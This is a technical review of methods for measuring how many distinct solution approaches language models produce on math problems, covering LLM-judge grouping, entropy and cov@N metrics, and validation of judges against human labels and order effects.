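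Each rule pushes the judge towards merging, so each probably reduces over-splitting but increases over-merging. "Equivalent reformulations" is the riskiest item on the list, because many different-looking proofs are equivalent at some level. In the chunked procedure, the second pass can't repair over-merging. The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributes. They developed the prompt on a separate set of problems, which keeps their later test against human labels fair.

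The prompt that Lee and colleagues use when choosing problems is, in one respect, more inclined to separate plans than the grouping judge is. It instructs the judge not to merge plans just because they belong to the same area of mathematics, and to treat different viewpoints as different approaches even when they compute the same quantity. One of its examples separates a solution that treats slope as a tangent from one that uses the angles lines make with the x-axis, but the grouping judge might merge the two as reformulations of one idea. A problem chosen as having three approaches can therefore have only two by the standard used for the final count. This matters little when comparing two models on the same problems, but it makes the absolute count harder to interpret.

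### Turning groups into a number

The raw count, or number of groups, is easy to understand, but it gives an approach that appears once the same weight as one that appears 60 times.

Entropy accounts for the sizes of the groups. If a share pᵢ of the solutions belongs to group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all solutions share one approach, and for a given number of groups it is highest when the groups are equal in size. With natural logarithms, four solutions split three to one have an entropy of 0.56, and four solutions with four different approaches have an entropy of 1.39.

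Petrov and colleagues use entropy to compare models. Average entropy per problem ranges from 0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.41 for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even the highest average is below the value for a three-to-one split, so on many problems, all of a model's correct solutions must have shared one approach. For their main ranking, they record only which of two models has the higher entropy on each problem, so the size of the difference does not affect the ranking.

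Reference coverage is the share of a list of known human approaches that a model's solutions include. Hu and colleagues call it cover@n, where n is the number of rollouts. Before they trained it, Qwen2.5-7B found two of the five human approaches to the geometry problem in 32 rollouts, for a coverage of 40%. On a combinatorics problem it found one of four, or 25%. With lists this short, a single matching decision changes the score by 20 or 25 percentage points. Approaches outside the list also don't count, so a model that found three valid approaches, none of them listed, would score zero.

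Lee and colleagues use cov@N, the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions sampled from the model. Despite the similar name, it doesn't require a list of human approaches. A formula gives the average number of groups over all possible draws of N solutions from the ones they have, so they don't need to estimate it by drawing repeatedly.

Suppose the judge has sorted M correct solutions into groups, and group i has nᵢ members. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N of the M solutions. A draw misses group i only if all N solutions come from the other M − nᵢ, which can happen in C(M − nᵢ, N) ways. The chance that group i appears is therefore 1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N), and adding these chances over all the groups gives

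cov@N = Σ (1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)).

For example, take 64 solutions in groups of 60, 2, 1 and 1, and let N be 16:

- The group of 60 always appears, because only four solutions lie outside it and the draw needs 16. It contributes 1.
- The draw misses the group of two with probability (48 × 47)/(64 × 63) = 0.56, so this group contributes 0.44.
- Each group of one appears with probability 16/64, so the two together contribute 0.50.

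The total is 1.94. The judge found four approaches, but a typical set of 16 solutions contains about two.

The next table compares this case with two others.

| Sizes of groups among 64 solutions | Raw count | Entropy | cov@4 | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| 32, 32 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.78 | 3.98 |

The first model is ahead of the second by raw count, well behind it by entropy, and almost level with it by cov@16. The order also depends on N, with the first model clearly behind at N = 4 but ahead from N = 18. A user who samples four solutions will therefore see more variety from the second model, while one who samples 64 will see more from the first. It makes sense to set N to the number of solutions a user will sample.

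A small N also reduces the effect of isolated mistakes. If the judge wrongly splits one solution from a group of 64, the raw count rises by 1 but cov@16 rises by only 0.25.

The set score that Orney and colleagues use in training is the number of groups in a set of four responses, divided by four. Its average over all 70 sets equals cov@4 divided by four if no response falls into the group for nonsense. However, their sets include incorrect responses, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

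### Unequal numbers of solutions

A larger sample usually contains more approaches, even if the model is the same. In the example above, the 64 solutions contain four approaches, while random subsets of 16 contain 1.94 on average and random subsets of four contain 1.25. A model with 64 correct solutions may therefore appear to use more approaches than one with 16 only because it solved the problem more often. Training usually raises accuracy, so comparing raw counts before and after training could hide a loss of approaches.

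The cov@N formula removes this advantage by using the same N for every model. Ecologists use the same calculation, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Each model needs at least N correct solutions to a problem, so Lee and colleagues kept only problems that every version of their smaller model, including the untrained one, solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts. Their figures therefore exclude harder problems, where training might add an approach that the model previously lacked.

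The formula also assumes that the judge would group 16 solutions the same way whether it received them alone or among 64. If the other solutions influence its verdicts, cov@16 differs from the average count the judge would give to separate batches of 16.

Sample size also affects entropy. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often. With one correct solution, its entropy is always 0. With two it averages 0.35, and with four, 0.54.

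This matters for the ranking by Petrov and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.80 correct solutions out of four, and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 1.19. The researchers compare two models only on problems that both solved, so neither is scored on easier problems than the other, but one model can still have four correct solutions to a problem and the other only one. The ranking barely changed when they repeated it on problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved. That restriction should bring the numbers of correct solutions closer together without making them equal. The ranking probably understates the variety of the less accurate models. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first in diversity with an average of only 1.30 correct solutions, so its lead may be larger than it appears.

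### Incorrect solutions

Researchers usually remove incorrect solutions before grouping, because a failed attempt may have no coherent approach for the judge to identify. Solutions can also be wrong in many different ways, so including them can make a model that often fails appear to use a wide range of approaches.

Petrov and colleagues repeated their comparison with incorrect solutions included as well as correct ones. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34% of the problems, rose from seventh to first of 13 models in diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93%, fell from tenth to last. The researchers take this as evidence that incorrect solutions distort the results. But some of the change may come from the number of solutions, because including all of them gives every model four per problem. A weak model with only one correct solution to a problem previously had an entropy of zero there, but with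 four solutions it could show variety. Testing the effect of incorrect solutions alone would require holding the number of solutions fixed.

The filter can be loose or strict. Lee and colleagues check only the final answer when they measure coverage, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the approach in the text works. Two of the six "correct" solutions in their angle bisector example put the triangle's right angle at the wrong corner, though the error is harmless there because neither solution uses the right angle. Petrov and colleagues also require the written argument to be complete. On 200 solutions, checking the answer alone agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole proof 73% of the time, and adding the completeness check raised agreement to 91.5%. Their problems are hard and they ask for full proofs, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary MATH problems.

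Incorrect solutions can be worth keeping. Orney and colleagues group all eight responses because they want a model in training to persist with a promising approach that it can't yet carry out. When they track the variety of successful approaches, they count groups among the correct responses only.

Hu and colleagues also group all eight rollouts, but they use group size to decide whether a correct solution is rare. Suppose four rollouts use one approach and all succeed, while four use another and only one succeeds. Both groups have four members, so the two approaches count as equally common. Among the correct solutions, though, the second is a quarter as common as the first. Counting failures makes sense for measuring how often the model tries an approach, but not for measuring how often the approach leads to a correct answer.

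### Running the model again

Even a perfect judge can count only the approaches in the solutions it receives. When Yang and colleagues ran their four models two more times on 20 problems, the combined total of approaches rose from 144 after one run to 167 after two and 177 after three. They seem to have counted an approach once for each model that found it, since 177 different approaches would average nearly nine per problem.

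The first run found 81% of the approaches from all three runs. The second run added 23 and the third added 10, so a fourth would probably have added a few more. A count from one run is better treated as a minimum than as the full range of what a model can do.

Researchers can check how consistent the judge's groups are by saving the solutions and running the judge on them again. If the groups change, the judge caused the difference, because the solutions are identical. If researchers rerun the model and the judge together, they can't tell whether a higher count comes from a new approach or from the judge dividing the old ones differently.

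## Checking the judge against human labels

Rerunning a judge on saved solutions shows whether it is consistent, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. To find out whether its groups are right, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Few have done this for mathematical approaches. The main tests so far use pairs of solutions, although the judge is used to group whole sets.

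### Eighty pairs of solutions

Lee and colleagues tested their judge on the 80 human-labelled pairs described earlier, which came from 20 MATH problems. Two annotators had labelled each pair. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16.

GPT-5.2, the study's main judge, matched 85% of the final labels and disagreed with people on only two of the 64 undisputed pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company, also matched 85% of the final labels but disagreed with people on seven of the undisputed pairs (89.1% agreement). The first two rows of the table give these published results, and the other rows are calculated from them.

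| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 pairs | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |
| 64 undisputed pairs | 62 (97%) | 57 (89%) |
| 16 disputed pairs | 6 (38%) | 11 (69%) |
| Average agreement with one annotator | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Cohen's kappa, if the final labels are balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The figure in the disputed row comes from subtraction. GPT-5.2 matched 68 labels in total and 62 of the undisputed ones, which leaves 6 of the 16 that the researchers settled. Coin tosses would match 8 on average, and 6 or fewer about 23% of the time. So there is no sign that GPT-5.2 draws the boundary where the researchers do when two educated readers disagree about it. These mismatches may not all be errors by the judge, since some of the pairs may have no right answer. But the judge still has to group these solutions, and the count depends on how it groups them.

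Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 85% agreement with the settled labels to the 80% agreement between their two annotators. It is fairer to compare the 80% with the judge's average agreement with a single annotator. The annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, and GPT-5.2 matched them on 62 of those. They gave opposite answers on the other 16, so any judge agrees with exactly one of them on each of these pairs. GPT-5.2 therefore agreed with an average annotator on 62 + 8 = 70 of the 80 pairs, or 87.5%. The highest possible score on this measure is 90%, so GPT-5.2 did about as well as the labels allow.

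The kappa of 0.70 assumes that half the final labels are "same approach". Chance agreement is then 50% however often the judge labels a pair "same", and (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The researchers balanced the pairs by their own labels, but the annotators may have shifted the balance a little, so 0.70 is approximate.

The two judges have the same overall score but did not make the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 was right on five more of the undisputed pairs and Claude on five more of the disputed ones, so they disagreed on at least 10 of the 80 pairs. A five-pair gap on the undisputed pairs is too small to show that either judge is better on clear cases. Even if Claude's seven errors there included both of GPT-5.2's, a difference this lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

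The 85% (68 out of 80) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 91%, which corresponds to a kappa between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. This interval assumes the pairs are independent, but each problem supplied four of them, and a single misreading of a problem may cause several errors. If errors within a problem had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 71% to 93%.

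The test is in some ways easier than the judge's ordinary work. The researchers removed solutions with faulty intermediate reasoning from the test, but the count includes every solution with a correct final answer. All the pairs also came from base models, which have not yet had further training such as RLVR. So the human labels include no solutions from RLVR-trained models, even though the study's main finding is about how RLVR changes the number of approaches.

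The published score also does not show whether the judge's 12 mistakes were mostly splits, mostly merges or an even mixture, each of which would affect a count differently.

Lee and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2 on its other task, deciding whether a problem has enough distinct plans to keep. Its precision of 0.964 means that people also accepted about 96% of the problems it accepted, and its recall of 0.871 means that it accepted about 87% of the problems that people did. In a separate comparison on plans written by GPT-5.2, the GPT-5.2 judge had a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.857, against 0.938 and 0.804 for Claude Sonnet 5. These results are weak evidence of how well the judge groups solutions, because in this step it reads at most four short plans, under a prompt that sets a lower bar for separating them, while grouping requires it to find the main idea in full solutions.

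### Which way the errors go

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a paper on choosing varied solutions as training data, does report the direction of its judge's errors. Lee and colleagues list it among studies that did not check their judge against people, but its appendix contains a check. Annotators picked 100 pairs of solutions, 50 with the same reasoning path and 50 with different ones. The judge, Qwen3-14B, saw both solutions with a summary of each and gave these verdicts:

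| People's label | Judge: different | Judge: same |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 41 | 9 |
| Same | 13 | 37 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 78 pairs, for a kappa of 0.56. It wrongly separated 26% of the pairs that belonged together and wrongly joined 18% of those that did not. The prompt may have encouraged these wrong separations, because it told the judge to assume that the solutions shared a high-level strategy and to look for differences within it.

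*Reasoning Path Divergence* describes this as strong alignment with human judgment. For the paper's purpose, which was to compare methods of picking out different pairs, it may be good enough. It would be a poor basis for a count, because ordinary batches of solutions are not balanced. In the earlier example of 64 solutions in groups of 60, 2, 1 and 1, about 88% of the pairs share an approach. Take 1,000 pairs of which 900 share one, and apply the judge's error rates:

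- Of the 900 same-approach pairs, it calls 234 different.
- Of the 100 different-approach pairs, it calls 82 different.

The judge would then give 316 "different" verdicts, and 74% of them would be wrong, compared with 13 of 54 (24%) in the balanced test. The share is higher because the judge has many more chances to split an approach than to merge two, not because the judge itself is worse.

This is a good argument for the rule Lee and colleagues gave their judge, which was to merge when in doubt. It is also a reason to publish the two error rates separately. Readers can use them to estimate how the judge would do on a batch with a different mixture of pairs, which they can't do from overall accuracy alone.

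### Two models that agree

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often check one model's verdicts against another's. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash as coders, and the two models chose the same approach label for 85.4% of the 924 solutions, with a kappa of 0.805. People reviewed and decided 184 solutions (19.9%), more than the 14.6% with conflicting approach labels. The rest of the 184 presumably involved disagreements over whether the solution was valid or its answer correct.

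People also reviewed 261 of the solutions on which the two models agreed, and they chose the same approach label as the models for 84.7% of them (kappa 0.793). The sample includes only solutions that were easy enough for the models to agree on and leaves out those most likely to reveal a bad judge, so these figures don't measure how well the models match people in general.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. When the two coders choose different labels, at most one of them can match a person's. Across those solutions, the average coder is therefore right no more than half the time. If people match 84.7% of the shared labels, the average coder's agreement with people over all 924 solutions is at most

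0.854 × 0.847 + 0.146 × 0.5 = 0.80.

If people often chose a third label for the disputed solutions, the figure could be as low as 72%. Yang and colleagues had people decide those cases, so the final labels should be better than either coder's. Anyone who copied the method with one coder and no human decisions should expect more errors than the published 84.7% suggests.

Agreement between two models is not enough to settle a label. In the sample, people disagreed with about 40 of the 261 labels that both models had chosen. If the rate was the same among the agreed solutions that nobody reviewed, people would have changed another 70 or 80 of the final labels. Some of those changes would be matters of opinion, since people also disagree with one another.

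Similar training could lead two models to the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with people on a task other than counting reasoning approaches. They asked three leading models and three senior law students to rate GPT-5.4's analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The models' ratings were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with the students'. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

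### Newer judges

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, used newer judges than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They grouped solutions with GPT-6.1 Sol and repeated the grouping with Claude Opus 5.5. The average adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.72. This index equals Cohen's kappa over all pairs, so the two newer judges agreed with each other about as well as GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels, though the comparison is rough because the human-labeled pairs were balanced. The groups therefore don't depend entirely on one model, but there were no human labels to show which judge was right when they differed.

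*Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, includes a human check of Claude Opus 5.5 on a related task. The judge compared two explanations of the same document and grouped the items that made the same point. Two annotators audited its work on 32 documents. On whether the items in a group made the same point, agreement scores were all between 0.92 and 0.98, both between the annotators and between the judge and people.

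This is encouraging, but points in an explanation are much shorter than mathematical solutions, and their meaning is easier to see from the wording. An audit is also easier to pass than an independent test, because the annotators started from the judge's groups, and a person who sees a reasonable group may accept it without thinking of another way to divide the items. The annotators also checked whether the judge had left out items that belonged in a group, which they would have missed by checking only the items already in it.

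### Random bundles as a control

Without human labels, researchers can still test whether a judge finds a shared approach where there probably isn't one. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues did this in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026), a study of how models represent mathematics internally. They recorded each model's internal activity as it solved problems, then used an algorithm to cluster the solutions by that activity. This gave 225 clusters across eight models and five collections of problems. To test whether a cluster corresponded to an approach, they showed the judge the cluster's five most typical solutions.

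The judge had to name the approach and say how many of the five solutions followed it. A cluster passed only if at least four solutions followed the approach and the approach was more specific than the problems' topic. The prompt told the judge to reject general labels such as "algebraic manipulation" unless the solutions shared a distinctive sequence of operations. As a control, the researchers gave the judge 80 bundles in the same format, each with five solutions picked at random from other clusters for the same model and collection.

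| Judge | Real clusters with a shared approach | Random bundles with a shared approach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 185 of 225 (82%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 of 225 (77%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |

If the judges had reported a shared approach for any five solutions, whether or not they shared one, the random bundles would have passed about as often as the real ones. The researchers had set limits in advance, including a maximum pass rate of 20% for the random bundles, and both judges met them. Some of the random bundles that passed may have been judged correctly, since five randomly picked solutions to grade-school problems can easily use the same method.

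However, the control is easier than the counting task. The five solutions in a random bundle usually solve different problems, so the judge is unlikely to group them together. Solutions to the same problem share numbers, notation and often opening steps, so different approaches look more alike. Part of the gap may also arise because the real bundles contained each cluster's most typical members and the random ones did not. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human labels for any of the bundles.

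Researchers could adapt the control to counting by giving the judge eight solutions to one problem, each using an approach that people agree is different from the others. Any group of two or more solutions would be an over-merge. A second control would use eight rewordings of one solution, so any count above one would be an over-split. A judge needs to pass both controls, because it could pass the first by never merging solutions or the second by always merging them.

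### Papers that give a prompt but no human check

Many papers describe a judge and print its prompt without reporting how well it agrees with people. Orney and colleagues do this for the judge they use in training, and so do Hu and colleagues. In part of their evaluation, Hu and colleagues matched solutions to human approaches by hand instead of using the judge, so this did not test it. In *FlowBalance* (2026), a model summarises each solution's strategy and a judge then groups the summaries. The prompt includes careful rules about surface variation, but including them does not show that the judge follows them.

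Some judges give a score instead of groups, so readers have no groups to inspect and a missing human check is more serious. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to read 32 solutions at once and rate their diversity from 0 to 10 on three scales. One scale covers differences in "reasoning flow or step order", so a model could raise its score by rearranging the steps of a single approach. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), the judge reads two sets of answers and decides which contains more distinct approaches, or declares a tie if the difference is unclear. The prompt excludes differences in wording, formatting and variable names, but the verdict doesn't include a count that a person could check.

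A diversity rubric can give misleading scores when researchers reuse it for a different number of solutions. In *DISA* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of eight solutions from 1 to 5, using a rubric that another team had written for 16. The lowest score requires at least 14 nearly identical solutions, which is impossible with eight. A score of 4 allows four to six solutions to share the most common approach. That is at most 38% of 16 solutions but up to 75% of eight, so a much less varied set can get the same score. The paper acknowledges the mismatch. Every method in its comparison was scored the same way, so their ranking may still be right, but the rubric's descriptions can't be used to interpret the scores.

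### From pairs to counts

Knowing a judge's accuracy on pairs, even from thorough testing, isn't enough to know how accurate its counts are. In each row of the next table, the judge groups 64 solutions to one problem and is right on about 85% of the 2,016 pairs. The last two columns give cov@16 for the correct groups and then for the judge's groups.

| Correct groups | Judge's groups | Pairs right | Correct cov@16 | Judge's cov@16 |
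|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59, 5 | 85.4% | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 64 | 59, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 84.9% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 59, 5 | 64 | 85.4% | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 32, 32 | 37, 27, with five solutions moved to the wrong group | 85.4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The same accuracy can thus produce a count that is more than twice the correct value, little more than half of it, or exactly right. The result depends on whether the errors create groups, remove them or only move solutions between them. Solutions that the judge wrongly isolates distort the count most for their share of the pairs, each adding 0.25 to cov@16.

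Lee and colleagues report that cov@16 for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 2.302 to 1.786 after ordinary RLVR training, a drop of 0.52. If the judge wrongly isolated two more solutions per problem for the base model than for the trained one, that error alone would account for 0.50 of the drop. A judge that wrongly isolated two solutions in a group of 64 would still be right on 94% of the pairs, a higher rate than GPT-5.2 achieved against human labels.

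The number of correct solutions varies by model and problem, so it helps to express this as a rate. Suppose the judge wrongly isolates a share s of M correct solutions. This creates sM false groups, each of which appears in a sample of N with probability N/M, so together they add sM × N/M = sN to the count, whatever M is. With N = 16, a difference of 3.2 percentage points in the rate of false isolation is enough to produce a gap of 0.52. A test with 80 pairs is far too small to rule out a difference of that size.

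The agreement figures alone can't establish the size of the reported loss. Averaging over many problems doesn't fix this, because every false split raises the count, so false splits can't cancel each other out. The loss may still be real, since the base model also scored higher when Claude Sonnet 5 did the grouping, though by less.

### When the errors cancel

A comparison between two models can be accurate even if both counts are wrong. If the judge adds 0.5 to each model's cov@16, the difference between them is unchanged. The errors cancel when the judge isolates the same share of each model's solutions. This is one reason to compare models on the same problems with the same judge, prompt and N.

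The share may differ if the models write differently. A base model's solutions may vary more in layout and wording than a trained model's, giving the judge more chances to split them. The judge's counts would then overstate the loss of approaches in training. If the training instead rewards varied wording, the trained model may get more false splits, and the counts could mask a real loss. The labels from Lee and colleagues can't show which happened in their experiments, because they cover only base models.

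A judge can over-merge approaches only when a model has at least two, so the more varied model loses more. Suppose one model averages three approaches per problem and another averages two, and the judge misses a quarter of all approaches after the first. It reports 2.5 and 1.75, which shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.75 but leaves the models in the right order. Over-merging therefore tends to understate differences between models if the judge treats them alike, whereas over-splitting can make equally varied models look different if it affects one more than the other.

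A confidence interval around the difference does not usually account for these grouping errors. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two training methods on 441 problems, using eight correct solutions per problem from each method. It found 0.37 more approaches per problem with the paper's own method, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.50. The interval reflects how much the difference varies between problems. If the grouping procedure consistently and wrongly split one method's solutions more often than the other's, adding problems would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true difference.

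Fu and colleagues grouped the solutions using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) rather than a judge, but they tested their procedure more thoroughly than most researchers who use a judge. Two university mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions without knowing which method had produced them, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The researchers fixed their grouping threshold before comparing the methods, then measured a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84 on held-back pairs. They also pooled both methods' solutions to each problem before grouping them, so the same groups applied to both.

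### Testing the count itself

A better test would ask people to group whole sets of solutions. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a base model with its trained version, using up to 64 solutions per problem and cov@16. The test could go as follows:

1. Pick 40 problems at random from the evaluation, with a fixed share from each subject. For each model, pick 16 of its correct solutions to each problem at random. Do not drop the ones that are hard to classify.
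2. Have two people group each set of 16 independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided.
3. Run the judge exactly as in the main study, on all the solutions, and note how it divides the 16 that people grouped.
4. Compare the number of groups. With 16 solutions and N = 16, the number of groups is cov@16, so no conversion is necessary.

This takes 1,280 solutions. At two minutes per solution, each annotator would need about 43 hours, and probably more in geometry, where people find approaches harder to tell apart. That is a lot of work for one paper, but other researchers could reuse the labelled sets to test their own judges.

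The main result should be the judge's average signed error in the count, reported separately for each model. Suppose people find an average of 2.0 approaches for the base model and 1.7 for the trained one, while the judge finds 2.4 and 1.9. The judge's errors are +0.4 and +0.2, so 0.2 of its reported gap of 0.5 comes from overcounting more for the base model. If that difference in error varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.6, checking 40 problems would give its average to within about 0.19. Narrowing this to 0.1 would take about 140 problems.

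The researcher should also report how many groups the judge wrongly split and how many it wrongly merged. An average error near zero could mean the judge is accurate or makes both kinds of mistake equally often. In the second case, the count could be wrong if the researcher used the judge on a model with a different mixture of approaches.

Disputed cases need separate treatment because a single agreed label hides how much the correct count depends on opinion. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasoning across languages and had annotators mark it as the same, partially different or substantially different. Annotators who group solutions could use the middle option when they doubt that two groups are distinct. Each set of solutions would then have a low count, with every doubtful pair of groups merged, and a high count, with all of them kept apart.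 If the low count is two and the high count is three, a judge that reports either is within the range of human opinion, but one that reports five is over-splitting.

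## Testing for effects of length, order and the other solutions shown

A judge's count may change with the order of the solutions, even though the order does not affect how many approaches they contain. The count may also change with the length of the solutions or the mix of solutions in the prompt. Tests on human-labelled pairs mostly miss these effects, because a pair has only two possible orders and is shown without other solutions.

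Length matters because a solution's main idea can take up one line among pages of algebra, abandoned attempts and checks. A judge will split one approach into several if it mistakes a long check for the main idea, and will merge different approaches if it matches solutions by the opening steps they share.

Order matters because a language model writes its answer from start to finish, so what it writes about early solutions can influence how it treats later ones. The judge that Orney and colleagues use describes each response and gives it a group number. Suppose the first response solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula. A later response that factors the equation fits the same group if the judge described the first as "solving algebraically", but needs a new group if the judge wrote "quadratic formula".

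The other solutions shown affect how different two solutions seem to the judge. If one solution solves a quadratic equation by formula and another by factoring, the judge will probably count two approaches. If a third plots the parabola and reads off where it crosses the axis, the judge may group the first two as "algebraic" and label the third "graphical", so the count stays at two although the set now contains three approaches. This error is more likely when the judge chooses its own criteria after reading the solutions, as in the prompt from Hu and colleagues.

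A judge may draw finer distinctions among eight similar solutions from one model than among eight varied solutions from another, which would bring the two counts closer together than they should be. Having the judge group both models' solutions in one call applies the same standard to both, but each model's count then depends on which other models' solutions are included.

### Grouping the same solutions in full sets and subsets

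Petrov and colleagues tested directly whether a judge groups the same solutions differently depending on which others it sees. For each problem, the judge first grouped all the solutions. It then grouped up to five random subsets of random size, each separately. For each subset, they removed all other solutions from the full grouping and calculated the Rand index between what remained and the new grouping. A judge unaffected by the other solutions, and with no randomness of its own, would score 100%.

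They gave the judge the solutions in three forms: short summaries, full texts, and lists of keywords naming the main techniques.

| What the judge read | Human solutions only | Human and model solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Full texts | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Keyword lists | 79.1% | 80.0% |

Summaries gave the most stable groups. Petrov and colleagues suggest that full texts distract the judge with irrelevant detail, especially in large sets, and that keywords leave out too much for it to identify how two approaches are related.

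The scores don't show how much of the instability comes from the other solutions. A judge can group solutions differently on two runs of the same prompt, and Petrov and colleagues don't report a score for rerunning the full set unchanged. If that rerun also scored 89%, the other solutions would have had almost no effect on the groups made from summaries. Changing the set would account for most of the disagreement if the rerun scored 99%. Even then, length and order could contribute, because using a subset also shortens the prompt and moves solutions to new positions.

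The gap between the scores for summaries (88.6%) and full texts (79.4%) is also hard to interpret, because the Rand index depends on how finely the judge divides the solutions. As an invented example, suppose the judge separates 80% of pairs when it reads summaries but only 50% when it reads full texts. Two unrelated groupings would then agree on 68% of pairs for summaries and 50% for full texts. Correcting for this chance agreement would give much closer scores of 0.64 and 0.59. Reporting the adjusted Rand index would show how much of the actual gap remains after this correction.

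### Why stable groups can give a wrong count

The count can change a lot even when the Rand index is high. For example, a judge shown the full set of solutions might put eight of them in four groups of two. When shown only those eight, it might keep one of the groups and put each of the other six solutions in its own group. The count would rise from four to seven, but only three of the 28 pairs would change, so the Rand index would be 25/28, or 89%, about the same as the best score in the table.

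A test of whether the count is stable should therefore compare the counts themselves. The subset test already produces both the number of groups left in the trimmed full-set grouping and the number in the new grouping.

Groups can be stable and still wrong. A judge that puts every solution in one group would score 100% on the subset test, and so would one that puts each solution in its own group. Petrov and colleagues checked for this by inspecting the groups, and found them mathematically sensible. A judge that always grouped solutions by notation could be just as consistent, and would be harder to spot.

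*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a different task, rating the quality of short answers, and found that judges could be very consistent yet agree poorly with people. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human rating. For Qwen, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so unreliable human ratings can't explain the models' low correlations with them.

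### Evidence on order

A brief search found no study that shuffles or pads the solutions given to a judge that counts approaches. The subset test was the closest. The evidence on order therefore comes from other tasks and is mixed.

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, found that the order of items had very large effects on models' accuracy. They gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items, each belonging to one of two classes, and asked which class was more common. The larger class always had 1,100 items and the other 900. They arranged the same items in seven ways, such as with the larger class first, in the middle or last, or in random order. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements. Models generally did best when the larger class came first.

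Some of that gap comes from picking the best and worst of seven results. With about 30 runs per arrangement, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 20 points. The reported gaps are much larger and run in a similar direction across models, so the arrangement has a real effect.

The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces in which four models reached wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. The researchers also told three models to consider every item, or to count in batches and add up the results. Neither instruction consistently improved accuracy.

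In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when a judge grouped computer programs. Their judge decides whether two programs would give the same outputs for the same inputs, and sequential comparison then sorts the eleven programs for each task into groups. They kept the first program in place and shuffled the other ten, repeating this ten times per task for 100 tasks in each of four settings.

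They used the number of groups to predict whether a program was correct, on the theory that a model that writes many different programs is probably unsure. They evaluated the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a correct program gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The table gives the range over the ten runs. The last column is for a score based on how many of the ten programs match the first one. Order can't affect that score, so any variation comes from the judge changing its verdicts.

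| Language and model writing the programs | Score based on the number of groups | Score that order can't affect |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71–0.75 | 0.64–0.69 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 0.80–0.83 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 0.86–0.88 | 0.89–0.91 |

In three of the four settings, the score based on the number of groups varied no more than the score that order can't affect, so most of its variation in those settings could be noise from the judge. For Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first score varied by 7 points and the second by 2, so order may have had some effect.

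However, the AUROC can stay stable even when the counts change for many tasks, if the same programs still rank highest. Bouchard and colleagues also report that the lowest correlation between any two runs was between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the setting, for the score based on the number of groups. If the counts have a standard deviation of 3 across tasks, a correlation of 0.95 still allows the count for a single task to differ by about one group between runs. Such changes would largely average out over many tasks if they were random, but they make the count for any one task unreliable.

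The two studies' results probably differ partly because of list length. Bouchard and colleagues' judge reads two programs per call, so it can't miss items in a long list. Chen and colleagues put 2,000 items in one prompt. The effect was still visible with 100 items, but they tested no shorter lists. A judge of approaches usually reads between eight full solutions and a few dozen summaries.

Chen and colleagues deliberately put items of the same class together, while Bouchard and colleagues shuffled theirs. A researcher who pools solutions from several models and lists them model by model may create blocks of similar solutions without meaning to. Shuffling the pool first avoids this.

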